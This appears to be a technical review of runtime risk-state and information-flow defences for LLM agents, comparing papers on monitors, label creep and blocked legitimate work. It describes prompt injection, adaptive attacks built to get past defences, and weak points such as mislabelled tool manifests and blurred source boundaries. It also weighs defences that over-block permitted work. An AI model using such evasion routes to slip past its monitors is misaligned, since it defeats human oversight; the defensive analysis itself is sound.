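Real tasks finish, but the chain has no "finished" state. If each step from Critical had a 7% chance of a violation and a 14% chance of completing the task, a violation would come first in only a third of cases (7 / (7 + 14) = 1/3). In the experiment, 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the useful figure is the risk within the expected length of a task.

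### Predicting violations without the state

The paper's totals for each category make it possible to check how much the state contributed:

| Category | Traces | Violating | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |
| All | 357 | 186 | 171 |

A monitor that kept no state and flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (11.7%). This calculation is not in the paper, and it uses all 357 traces, whereas SafetyDrift's 94.7% and 11.8% come from the 72 test traces.

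Flagging every communication and data-handling trace in the test set would probably match SafetyDrift's score exactly. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the traces into two sets with similar proportions of each category and of violations. The test set, a fifth of the traces, should therefore contain 20 communication traces, all violating, and 20 data-handling traces, 16 violating and 4 safe. Flagging these 40 would catch 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe traces, as SafetyDrift did.

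The risk estimates suggest why the two methods agree. In data-handling tasks, the five-step risk was between 56% and 67% from every level. The monitor worked best with a threshold of about 40% to 50%, so whatever the state, a data-handling task would be above the threshold and a technical task below it.

SafetyDrift's warning time doesn't show that the state helped either, because flagging a task at the start gives the longest possible warning. The state can help by delaying the alarm. SafetyDrift usually raised no alarm until the agent reached Mild, so an agent that had read only public files could keep working. The right measure of that benefit is how much harmless work the agent completes before the alarm.

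Another problem is that the labels count even a properly cleaned email as a violation, so an alarm on such an email counts as a success when it should count as a false alarm. Suppose 30 of the 100 communication traces involved properly cleaned emails. The category rule would then catch 150 of 156 real violations, but it would wrongly flag 50 of 201 safe traces, or 25%. SafetyDrift's false-alarm rate would rise similarly if it flagged the same traces.

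SafetyDrift's fixed rules define both the state and most of the labels. A runtime that refused any call leading to Violated would therefore catch nearly every labelled violation with almost no false alarms, but this would not show that it could detect a real leak. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against using the state to block calls. It does show that the state added little to a forecast when the kind of task already predicted the outcome.

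### Harmless twins that end in the same action

Cong and colleagues designed LatentRiskBench so that neither the kind of task nor the final action gives away the answer. They started with a harmless workflow and edited its earlier steps until the same final action broke a policy. They rejected a case if rewording or reordering the steps without changing the underlying facts changed the verdict. The 100 main cases are divided evenly among four causes:

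| Cause | Risky version | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated data | A form for a partner combines customers' identities with their purchases | The form contains only group statistics |
| Destination | An order notice goes to someone not linked to the order | The notice goes to the verified customer |
| Missing approval | The agent publishes a sale before a required approval | The approval is on record |
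| Changed goal | Saving the shop's settings changes something the user didn't ask for | Saving changes only the requested banner |

The evaluator that reconstructed the workflow's state caught 96% of these violations. Existing safeguards did much worse, even when they looked effective by the usual measure. The middle column below shows that measure, which counts violations visible in the outcome across all the risky workflows, including easier ones. The last column shows the share of the 100 main cases in which the safeguard left the violation in place.

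| Safeguard | Visible violations in the outcome | State-dependent violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for each step | 10% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3, a content-moderation model | 60% | 100% |
| Rules that can read earlier steps | 12% | 92% |
| Model judge | 7% | 67% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole run | 3% | 39% |

The paper's combined scores overstate how well the safeguards work. They match a weighting that counts the benchmark's 100 state-dependent cases as only 24. If all 100 were counted, the rules for each step would leave 79% of all violations in place instead of the reported 59%. The separate figures in the last column are more useful.

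Cong and colleagues also checked their evaluator against two people who labelled 148 items without seeing its answers. On the state-dependent items, the evaluator caught 92% of the violations they identified and passed 92% of the items they considered harmless. Other models in the same role also caught most of the violations, but the share of harmless twins they passed varied more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97% of the violations but passed 82% of the twins, while GPT-4o-mini, the main evaluator, passed 94%.

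These results support using the history but don't directly support the rule that risk can only rise. The evaluator is a language model that reconstructs facts such as recipients and approvals, and some of those facts can change in either direction. A state with only a secrecy level would treat most of the twins like their risky versions. It might separate the two partner forms if the group statistics had a lower label than the customer records and the agent never opened those records. It wouldn't distinguish a verified customer from a stranger, or an approved sale from an unapproved one. A company can find missing fields by testing its state on such pairs.

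### Removing the state from a monitor

The most direct way to measure the state's contribution is to remove it and rerun the same test. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) does this with a monitor that records which data went into each file. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report and tries to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient, so only the report's origin shows that sending it is a violation.

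Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor adds the origins of everything that went into it. This record of origins is a per-file version of the monotone state, because copying or summarising data never removes an origin. The tests used matched harmful and harmless tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B as the agent:

| Version of the monitor | Violations detected that depend on earlier steps | False alarms | Unsafe actions carried out |
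|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| Without accumulated state | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |

Without a monitor, the agent carried out 52 unsafe actions in 120 runs. Adding the complete monitor reduced this to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. A second agent, based on Qwen3-8B, showed nearly the same changes.

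This is better evidence for the state than SafetyDrift's result. Removing the accumulated state cut detection from 86% to 20% and barely changed the number of false alarms, so the state was helping the monitor distinguish violations from permitted behavior. The last row also shows that a state is only useful alongside the right rule. Without the user's instruction to send only totals, the monitor missed most violations and raised three times as many false alarms.

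However, the tests used only 24 pairs of task templates, with five scripted variations of each for the detection figures. The monitor also had a complete record of what the tools did. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of that record, detection fell to 51 of 80. The monitor blocked any action it couldn't assess, so the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks.

### Attackers who know the design

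Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows only whether it resists those attacks, and an attacker who knows the defence can choose others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on twelve published defences that trained the model or screened its text. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them.

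Fixed rules outside the model should be harder to defeat, but there is little direct evidence so far. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permission rules, with a small open model as the agent. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Attacks designed to get past it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The adapted attacks did worse than the ordinary ones, which suggests they were weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the changes meant to get past Progent made the instructions less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, so some of the protection may have come from the agent doing less.

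Hossain and colleagues found a clearer effect. Against a fixed set of attacks adapted to their monitor, detection fell from 69 to 60 of 80 violations, and unsafe actions carried out doubled from 6 to 12. The monitor still prevented most of the harm, but its score on the standard attacks overstated how well it handled adapted ones.

For a monotone state, such a test should focus on the conditions its guarantee depends on. The testers should know the rules and labels, and check whether any tool bypasses the runtime's checks, whether any sensitive source has too low a label, and whether untrusted text can influence an approval. They should also count harm across a series of tasks, because a test that ends with each task cannot detect harmful work that someone has split across several.

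### One wrong label can leave a path open

Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, shows how a good average score can hide a wrong label in a manifest, the file that tells a runtime what each tool may read and where its output may go. Tests of systems such as ChainCaps usually report the share of attacks blocked. If a company has 60 confidential sources and one is wrongly marked as safe to send outside, a runtime tested with one attack on each source blocks 59 of 60, or 98%, but data can still leak from the mislabeled source.

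If each of *M* labels has an independent chance *p* of being wrong in this way, the chance of at least one open path is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

Karunanithi generated catalogues of tools in which about 30% of the tools read confidential data and 8% of those had a wrong label, then tested them with the ChainCaps software:

| Tools in the catalogue | Confidential sources | Attacks blocked | Catalogues with an open path |
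|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99.4% |

The software behind *APPA*, which also enforces labels, made the same decision on every path in a repeat of the tests. The monotone rule cannot correct these errors, because reading a confidential source labeled Public never raises the state. A session-wide state would still refuse the outbound call if the agent had also read a source correctly labeled Confidential, but Karunanithi did not test combinations of sources.

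The 99.4% figure depends on mistakes being independent, which is unrealistic when one person or model writes all the labels. Karunanithi asked 15 language models to write manifests and found that some made many mistakes and others almost none. If mistakes followed that pattern at the same 8% average rate, about 35% to 50% of the 200-tool catalogues would have an open path. About 92% of attacks are blocked in either case, so the block rate can't be used to tell the two patterns apart.

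The problem also appeared with real tools. Karunanithi used 114 tools from four services, including GitHub and Sentry, and compared the models' labels with rules written by experts. The models' manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but 9 of the 15 left at least one path open. When the models also received the company's policy, 6 of the 15 left a path open. One of those six, from a leading model that had made a single mistake, blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

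An open path in these tests means that the runtime would allow a leak, not that an attacker would find it. A company can check for open paths before it puts an agent to work by trying to send data from every confidential source through every kind of outbound channel. Testing one channel isn't enough. Among catalogues of 200 tools with realistic mistakes, tests that tried only web requests found an open path in 30%, while tests that also tried email and file transfers found one in 99.4%.

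## Measuring how much legitimate work the state blocks

A monotone risk state blocks legitimate work mainly through label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they block work that would have been safe. Labels spread because once a system marks information as sensitive, it also marks the output of every operation that uses it, as Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

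One of the office jobs used to test *APPA* shows how this happens. A user asks an agent to confirm that an employee's HR record is on file, log a ticket about the check, and send all staff a routine email that the user has already worded. With one state for the whole session, the job could go like this:

1. The agent opens the HR record, and the state rises to Confidential.
2. The agent writes the ticket. It says only that the check is complete, but the runtime labels it Confidential because the agent wrote it after the read.
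3. The agent tries to send the staff email. Nothing in it comes from the record, but the runtime refuses because the state is now too high for a message to all staff.

If the agent had sent the email first, the runtime would have allowed all three steps. After the HR read, nothing else the agent reads can reverse the refusal. *APPA* proves this for any rule that gets stricter as the label rises. Another agent that later opens the ticket takes on its Confidential label, so the runtime may refuse that agent's actions too.

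### What makes label creep severe

A raised state blocks little legitimate work if the task is nearly over. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) notes that runs in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agent security, last only three to five calls. To study longer work, it joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. *APPA* notes that an AgentDojo task typically reads something and then acts once, so no later harmless step depends on the label. Tests on AgentDojo therefore probably understate how much legitimate work a raised state blocks in long tasks.

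The timing of the first sensitive read also matters. Suppose a session makes *n* calls in one shared context, and *b* of them, at random positions, read sensitive data. The first sensitive call comes on average at position

(n + 1) / (b + 1)

If a task has 20 calls in random order and 4 are sensitive, the first sensitive call comes at position 4.2 on average, so an average of 16.8 calls (84%) run in the raised state. With only one sensitive call, the average is still 10.5 calls (52.5%). If the agent could leave all four sensitive calls until last, only those four would run in the raised state.

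Coarse levels block legitimate work by treating different recipients alike. In one of *APPA*'s tests, an agent had to send customer information to people who were allowed to have it. Two configurations of FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries and all 30 authorised ones, because their policies did not specify who could receive each record. *APPA*'s own policy, which did specify this, also blocked every unauthorised delivery, and the agent completed 24 of the 30 authorised ones. The other six failed because the agent used the wrong tool or reworded a required message. *APPA*'s developers configured both systems, so these results are evidence about the policies rather than about what FIDES can do.

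### The cost of errors that never expire

Some runtimes use a classifier to decide whether new data is sensitive or suspicious. If the classifier wrongly raises the state, the error lasts until the task ends. Suppose this happens with probability *p* at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of getting through one step without a false rise is 1 − p, so the chance of at least one in *n* steps is

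1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a *p* of 1%, a false rise becomes likely in long tasks:

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one false rise | Average share of steps in a falsely raised state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |

If each error lasted only one step, the last column would be 1% in every row. To keep the chance of a false rise below 5% over 50 steps, the classifier would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step instead of 1%.

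Real errors are rarely independent. A classifier that misreads one kind of invoice will do so in every task that contains one and rarely in others. Such concentrated errors affect fewer tasks than the table shows, but for the affected users the same job fails every time. A false rise blocks no work if the task has already read data at that level or has no outbound calls left to make.

A fixed label avoids random errors, but it can still be wrong. If someone marks the company's public price list as Confidential, every task that opens it can no longer make outbound calls.

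### Deciding which blocks are mistakes

Counting every block in a harmless task overstates the cost, because agents sometimes attempt things that the task did not authorise. *TACT-Bench* (2026) counts a block as an error only if the task authorised the call. It tested a defence called Policy-Guard, which holds some calls until the agent completes a checklist step, such as asking for confirmation. In 1,242 harmless runs, Policy-Guard blocked at least one call in 307 (24.7%). The blocked calls divide as follows:

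| Blocked call | Number |
|---|---|
| Not authorised by the task | 52 |
| Authorised, and allowed later in the run | 175 |
| Authorised, but never allowed | 147 |

The last group was spread over 101 runs (8.1%), and 100 of those runs failed. Total failures rose by only 83, from 91 without a defence to 174 with Policy-Guard, so some of those 100 runs would have failed anyway. The same method would suit a monotone state, although fewer blocked calls would probably succeed later, because completing a checklist doesn't lower the state.

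A company can also count how often a person has to step in. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define two measures. The first is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks that an agent completes. The second is the completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks

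If the consultant is allowed to have the customer summary, the email task needs one approval, so it counts as a failure when *k* is 0 and as a success when *k* is 1.

In earlier results, rules based on data labels reduced the number of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30%, but Kolluri and colleagues point out that this compares a protected agent that gets no approvals with an unprotected one that can do anything. Many agents in use already ask a person before every consequential action. Compared with that practice, a basic label system needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals and completed just as many tasks. A state can therefore save people work if it replaces prompts they would otherwise have to answer.

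### A simulation of label creep between agents

Gregory and colleagues studied how label creep depends on the way a company divides work among agents. In their model, each agent has its own state, and a network determines which agents can communicate directly. A task is a set of tool calls, each belonging to one agent, and some calls need the results of earlier ones. When an agent needs another agent's result, the result travels along the shortest path between them, and every agent on that path takes on the result's label.

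There are two labels, low and high. Certain calls introduce the high label, and no agent's label can fall. The measure of utility loss is

loss = calls that introduce or run under the high label / all calls

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a call that needs sensitive data has to run under the high label. Gregory and colleagues therefore also calculated the loss for an ideal network, in which agents are directly linked if and only if they need each other's results. Excess loss is a network's loss minus the ideal network's loss.

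They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each, divided the calls among five agents, and simulated many possible orders. With four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was:

| Network | How information travels | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one central agent | About 5 percentage points |
| Hierarchy | Through managers and a supervisor | About 4 points |
| Ring | Around a circle of agents | About 3 points |
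| Mesh | Directly between any two agents | None |

Five percentage points is one call in a 20-call task. The star topology does worst because its central agent handles everyone's messages. Once a sensitive result has passed through that agent, every later message through it carries the high label.

Across nine networks, loss had a Spearman correlation of −0.96 with density, the share of possible direct links that exist. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that a denser network always had a lower loss. Direct links therefore help within this model, but the correlation doesn't measure how much, and nine networks is a small sample.

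Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each one has a separate context. But a company has to monitor every link, and a mesh of *n* agents has n(n − 1)/2 of them, so 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also reduced the loss, and this needs less monitoring than adding agents if the company can organise its tools that way.

The simulation runs random tasks without a language model. These tasks may not resemble real ones, where one agent often does all the reading and another all the writing. The loss also measures how far the high label spreads, not how much work fails. If a single agent did the customer-email task, the loss would be 100%, because the agent would read the emails first and then make its other two calls under the high label. However, a runtime would refuse only the outbound email, and might be right to do so. The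 simulation is therefore better for comparing ways to arrange agents than for predicting how many tasks a company would lose.

### Completed tasks with a real model

*APPA* measured failed tasks directly. It ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 20 office jobs, ten times each, and then removed the features that help an agent continue after a block. These included the ability to act on a list of permitted ways forward and the ability to read risky material in a separate branch, so that the main task doesn't take on the material's label.

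| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90.5% |
| Full *APPA* | 88.0% |
| Without separate branches | 56.5% |
| Without the ability to act on ways forward | 35.0% |

With the full system, enforcement reduced task completion by only 2.5 percentage points. When the agent couldn't act on the options for continuing, it completed fewer than half as many tasks. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions with enforcement, so the extra restriction did not measurably improve security.

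These jobs are a severe test because the developers wrote them to require further work after a sensitive read. A company whose agents mostly read internal files and answer questions would lose much less legitimate work. The 200 runs repeat the same 20 jobs ten times, so they are not 200 independent tasks.

### Block rates in DSCC's catalogue

Schneider and colleagues measured over-restriction by testing every combination of the 16 policies in DSCC's catalogue, which govern 32 tools. Taint mode, unlike the default clearance mode, lets a tool handle data above its own level.

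| Combinations tested | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Sets of three tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The rates for tools are lower because many tools share a policy. The 992 pairs include each pair in both orders, which doesn't affect the percentage.

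Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages describe the catalogue. In clearance mode, DSCC rejects any pair of policies at different secrecy levels. The catalogue has 6 Confidential policies, 5 Internal, 3 Public and 2 Restricted, which gives 15 + 10 + 3 + 1 = 29 pairs at the same level. DSCC also rejects the 4 that combine the email policy with another Internal one, leaving 25 permitted pairs out of 120. If a different company had 8 policies at each of two levels, and no other rule applied, the same algorithm would permit 56 pairs and block 53%.

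The percentages also give every combination equal weight. Few users need an air-gapped laboratory and a Slack message in the same session, but that pair counts as much as reading a file and editing it. The percentages include some correct blocks, too. To estimate the share of user tasks that would fail, a company would have to run DSCC on the sets of tools its own tasks use.

Such a test could give a result worse than 79.2%. Twenty-two of the tools in the catalogue imitate those of a coding agent. Reading a file is Confidential, updating a to-do list is Internal, running a shell command is Restricted, and searching the web is Public and outbound. Clearance mode would block a session that reads a file and updates a to-do list. Taint mode would allow that session, even with the shell added, but would block it if web search were added. A developer who wanted the agent to look up an error message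 and then fix the code could not start the session in either mode.

### When a wrongly blocked task is not recoverable

Schneider and colleagues defend strict blocking by comparing the harm from the two kinds of error. A wrongly blocked task annoys the user, but someone can notice the problem and correct the policy, and DSCC helps by reporting which control caused the refusal. Nobody can take back leaked data, so they conclude that running DSCC on every session is a safe default. They also expect it to block little legitimate work, because it permits nearly all combinations within a single secrecy level. However, the coding example shows that ordinary work can need several levels.

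The argument is reasonable for a single decision, but the total cost also depends on how often each error occurs. Let *q* be the share of blocked calls that would have caused a leak, *L* the cost of a leak and *B* the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is worthwhile when qL > (1 − q)B, which means

q > B / (B + L)

If a leak does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, blocking prevents more harm than it causes when more than about 1 in 1,000 blocked calls would have leaked data. If only 1 in 5,000 would have, the wrong blocks together do about five times as much harm as the leak that blocking prevents, even though each wrong block is recoverable.

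Some wrong blocks also do permanent harm. Suppose an agent investigating a break-in reads confidential server logs and then tries to tell an outside hosting company which machine to disconnect. If the runtime refuses the call and a manager takes two hours to review the refusal, the intruder has two more hours to copy data. Ending the session can also leave work half done, for example when an agent has cancelled a traveller's flight but not yet booked the replacement. The designer should therefore decide, for each outbound tool, how long a refused call can safely wait and who can approve it within that time.

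The defence also assumes that users leave the control on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 study participants chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

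These studies concern approval prompts, not risk states, and their samples are small or consist of cases that had already gone wrong. They still suggest what would happen if a state led to frequent approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list. Because the email comes from an untrusted source, reading it could lead to a separate request for each item.

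If people switch a control off for some tasks, its protection falls in proportion. A strict state that stops 95% of leaks but runs in only half of risky tasks stops 47.5% overall, which is worse than a looser state that stops 80% and always stays on. The loss could be greater than this, because people are most likely to switch the state off in the tasks where it blocks the most work. Those tasks often combine private data with outbound calls, so leaks are also most likely there. A trial should therefore record how often the state blocks users, how often they disable it, and how often they approve a request within a second or two.

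### Labels on sessions and labels on items

Much label creep comes from giving everything in a session the same label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

*AgentKernel* illustrates the problem with a session that contains three items. Each has one label for trust and one for secrecy:

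| Item | Its own label | Label it gets from the session |
|---|---|---|
| The user's stated preference | Trusted, public | Untrusted, secret |
| A private email | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
| An excerpt from a web page | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, secret |

None of the three items is both untrusted and secret, but their join is both. If the agent saves the user's preference for later, the session label stops it from using the preference in a public message or a trusted decision. *AgentKernel* calls session-level labels sound but unusable, and supports this with the example rather than a measurement. "Unusable" is too strong for short tasks or for tasks that need no outbound call after a sensitive read.

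*AgentKernel* labels each saved item separately. It divides the conversation into segments by source, extracts the items worth saving, and identifies which segments support each item. It then looks for the least restrictive label that still covers that support, within a set tolerance. This way, a saved preference can stay trusted and public.

*AgentKernel* is weakest at the step that matches items to sources. If an attacker writes text that blurs the boundary between a trusted and an untrusted segment, *AgentKernel* may give the item too low a label, which would break the monotone state's guarantee. It relies on separate limits on each tool to contain the damage, but those limits may still allow a tool to send a mislabelled item to a permitted recipient.

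*RTBAS* uses finer labels but handles matching errors more safely. Before each step, a screening model selects the parts of the conversation that seem relevant, and the runtime joins their labels. The runtime then hides from the main model any text whose label is stricter than the joined label. If the screening model misses a secret passage, the runtime hides that passage, so the main model may fail at the task but cannot leak the secret.

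The developers of *RTBAS* compared this with asking the user whenever the context held any private data. They wrote 37 test cases about shopping, payments and flight booking:

| Method | Needless confirmations | Needed confirmations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if any private data is in the context | 11 of 37 (30%) | 0 of 37 |
| Ask only if the relevant parts are private | 3 of 37 (8%) | 4 of 37 (11%) |

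The paper swaps its definitions of these two errors, but its discussion of the results makes clear which is which. The test was small and used GPT-4o, an older model, so the exact rates may not carry over to current agents. Finer labels removed most of the needless confirmations, but the screening model introduced a new kind of error.

The session-wide label is safer for an outbound call from the current session, unless the runtime can hide the other material. Item labels are more useful for files that tools copy without showing them to the model, as in Tether.

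## Lowering or containing the state without undoing its protection

The agent's later actions should not lower a monotone risk state, because neither good behaviour nor a good explanation removes data from the model's context. Only an authority outside the agent, such as the data's owner or a program the company has reviewed, should be able to make an exception. Each exception needs a stated reason and should cover only particular data, a particular recipient and a limited time.

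*SafeFlow* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, holds a risky call until it meets a fixed list of conditions, including that the task authorises the target. A language model can point out evidence for these conditions, but its explanation can't authorise the release. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work similarly. A model may propose a file path or a time interval, but only trusted code can check the value and release it for use in one particular field. The model's general explanations can never be released this way.

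A designer should first try to keep the state from rising, because avoiding the need for an exception is safer than making one. If sensitive data has to enter the context, the runtime can try to limit which outputs inherit its label. Releases are the last resort because each one depends on a decision that could be wrong, but most companies will still need some. Gregory and colleagues concluded from their simulation that better arrangements of agents reduce label creep but can't fully prevent the loss, so systems also need declassification, an authorised lowering of a secrecy label for a stated release.

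### Keeping data out of the model's context

An agent can often move data without reading it. In FIDES, the Microsoft system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the runtime takes any tool result whose label is stricter than the current context's, stores it in a variable, and gives the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model receives a name such as "#read_emails_0" instead of their text. The model uses that name in its call to send the message, and the runtime replaces it with the emails just before the call runs.

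The context and the emails keep their existing labels. The runtime checks the label of each argument when it inserts the hidden text, so a secret in a variable still can't go to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Hiding the secret only keeps it from restricting unrelated calls. For untrusted data, a company can require that the choice of tool and recipient come from trusted text, but allow untrusted text in the message body.

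If the user wants a summary, FIDES gives the variable to a second model that has no tools. It stores the summary in another variable, which carries the joined labels of everything the second model received. An instruction hidden in one of the emails could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't make the main model call a different tool.

Some tasks are harder because the next step depends on what the data contains. Suppose the agent should create a calendar entry only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. The main model has to learn whether one does. FIDES lets the second model answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no, and records the format as part of the label. A company's policy can then allow the agent to act on a yes/no answer drawn from untrusted emails. The answer may be false, but it carries at most one bit, whereas free text could carry new instructions.

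The developers tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. These are the completion rates without attacks, with a simple average of the four environments in the last column:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
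| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Enforcing the rules lowered the ordinary agent's score by about 42 percentage points, and hiding data recovered about 8 of those points. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the reported gain doubled to 16%. Current models would probably do better still, because some failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of variables. Other failures would remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules deliberately forbid.

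No real attack succeeded while the rules were on, whether or not the agent hid data. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. Hiding data made the agent more useful, but it added no security beyond the rules.

These tests hid data only because it was untrusted, so they don't show how much work hiding data would save under a secrecy state. FIDES also doesn't control what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the agent creates a calendar entry only when a secret email asks for one, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the email.

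### Letting a sub-agent take on the label

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) moves the risky reading into a sub-agent. Its agents act by writing Haskell programs, which an automatic check can reject before they run if they contain forbidden kinds of action. An existing Haskell library, LIO, tracks labels while the program runs. One of its functions runs part of a program separately, so that the label of that part can rise without raising the label of the outer program. The outer agent receives the result as a sealed value, and opening it would raise the outer agent's label.

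The sub-agent keeps its tools, unlike the second model in FIDES, but their use is subject to label checks that become stricter once it has read untrusted data. For example, it could read a web page, use other tools and draft a message. The outer agent can then pass the sealed draft to a sending tool, which checks the draft's label and the recipient.

Every model that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 standard attacks in the Slack part of AgentDojo, even without label rules. They therefore simulated a worse case, in which any sub-agent that read an attacker's text carried out the instructions in it. Without the rules, the system resisted 425 to 621 of 735 such attacks, depending on the model. With the rules, it resisted all 735, so the protection did not depend on the model ignoring the attacker's instructions. But the rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work, and the share of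 tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

*APPA* offers a similar separation for agents that don't write Haskell. The main agent can start a child branch, which receives a copy of the conversation so far and starts with the parent's label. Starting the child at Public would in effect reset the label, even though the copied conversation may already contain secrets. If the parent discards the branch, the parent's label doesn't change. If the parent accepts a result, the result's label joins the parent's unless a registered rule assigns a different one.

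For example, a support agent could send a child agent to read a public issue page and allow it to return only a ticket number, plus a severity and a component chosen from fixed lists. This keeps free text out of the main context. But *APPA* warns that checking the format doesn't declassify anything, since a number can carry a secret and a severity from the list can be false. The company has to decide separately whether to trust the returned values. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo its external effects.

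### Labelling outputs by the inputs they used

When sensitive data must enter the context, the runtime can try to give each output a narrower label than the whole session's. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs a model actually used for a given output, so that the runtime can attach only those inputs' labels.

Language models pass information between positions in a text through attention, a set of weights that control how much each position draws on earlier ones. Xu and colleagues prove that small changes to an input can affect the output only through later positions' attention to it. Models also attend to text they don't use, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. It needs one extra pass through a model, which took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call in the tests. Sightline can use an open model to analyse a closed model's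 recorded calls about as accurately as the open model's own.

In a replay of 120 turns from 106 runs of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, Sightline removed 50.0% of label creep, measured as labels from inputs that the agent's tool call didn't use. The best of seven alternatives removed 38.3%. Sightline's episode miss rate was 3.9%.

A miss occurs when the runtime drops the label of an input that the output used. Suppose a user asks whether anyone earns more than 100,000, and the model checks the salary table and answers "no". If Sightline links the answer only to the user's question, the runtime treats the answer as public and may send it outside the company. The monotone state's guarantee depends partly on labels never understating sensitivity, and a miss breaks that condition. A miss doesn't always cause a leak, because another input may supply the same label or the output may never leave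 the company.

The 3.9% is the average chance of dropping a true link from a randomly chosen run. The share of runs with at least one miss could be much higher. If a run contained ten true links and misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.961¹⁰, or about 33%. In practice, misses tend to cluster, so fewer runs would contain one, but those runs would lose several labels.

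The miss rate also holds only if the data the agent encounters in use resembles the data used to set the cutoff, and an attacker has an incentive to make it different. In the test, a rule that blocked calls with untrusted labels stopped all 34 attack calls, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The attacks came from a standard benchmark, not from someone trying to defeat Sightline.

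For messages inside the company, an occasional missed label may be acceptable if it means less work is blocked. Messages to outsiders should still carry the full session label.

### Why secrecy and trust need separate fields

Declassification permits particular secret information to reach someone, while endorsement is an authorised decision to treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated use. If a runtime stores secrecy and trust on one scale, an exception for one can accidentally remove the protection for the other.

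Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, describe a runtime for coding agents that keeps two fields. Its trust field has four values, Trusted, Sanitized, Derived and Untrusted, and its secrecy field is either Public or Sensitive. Suppose a stranger's bug report contains invisible characters that disguise a command, and someone has pasted a working password into it:

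| What the runtime has done | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Received the report | Untrusted | Sensitive |
| Removed the invisible characters | Sanitized | Sensitive |
| Removed only the password | Untrusted | Public |
| Removed both | Sanitized | Public |

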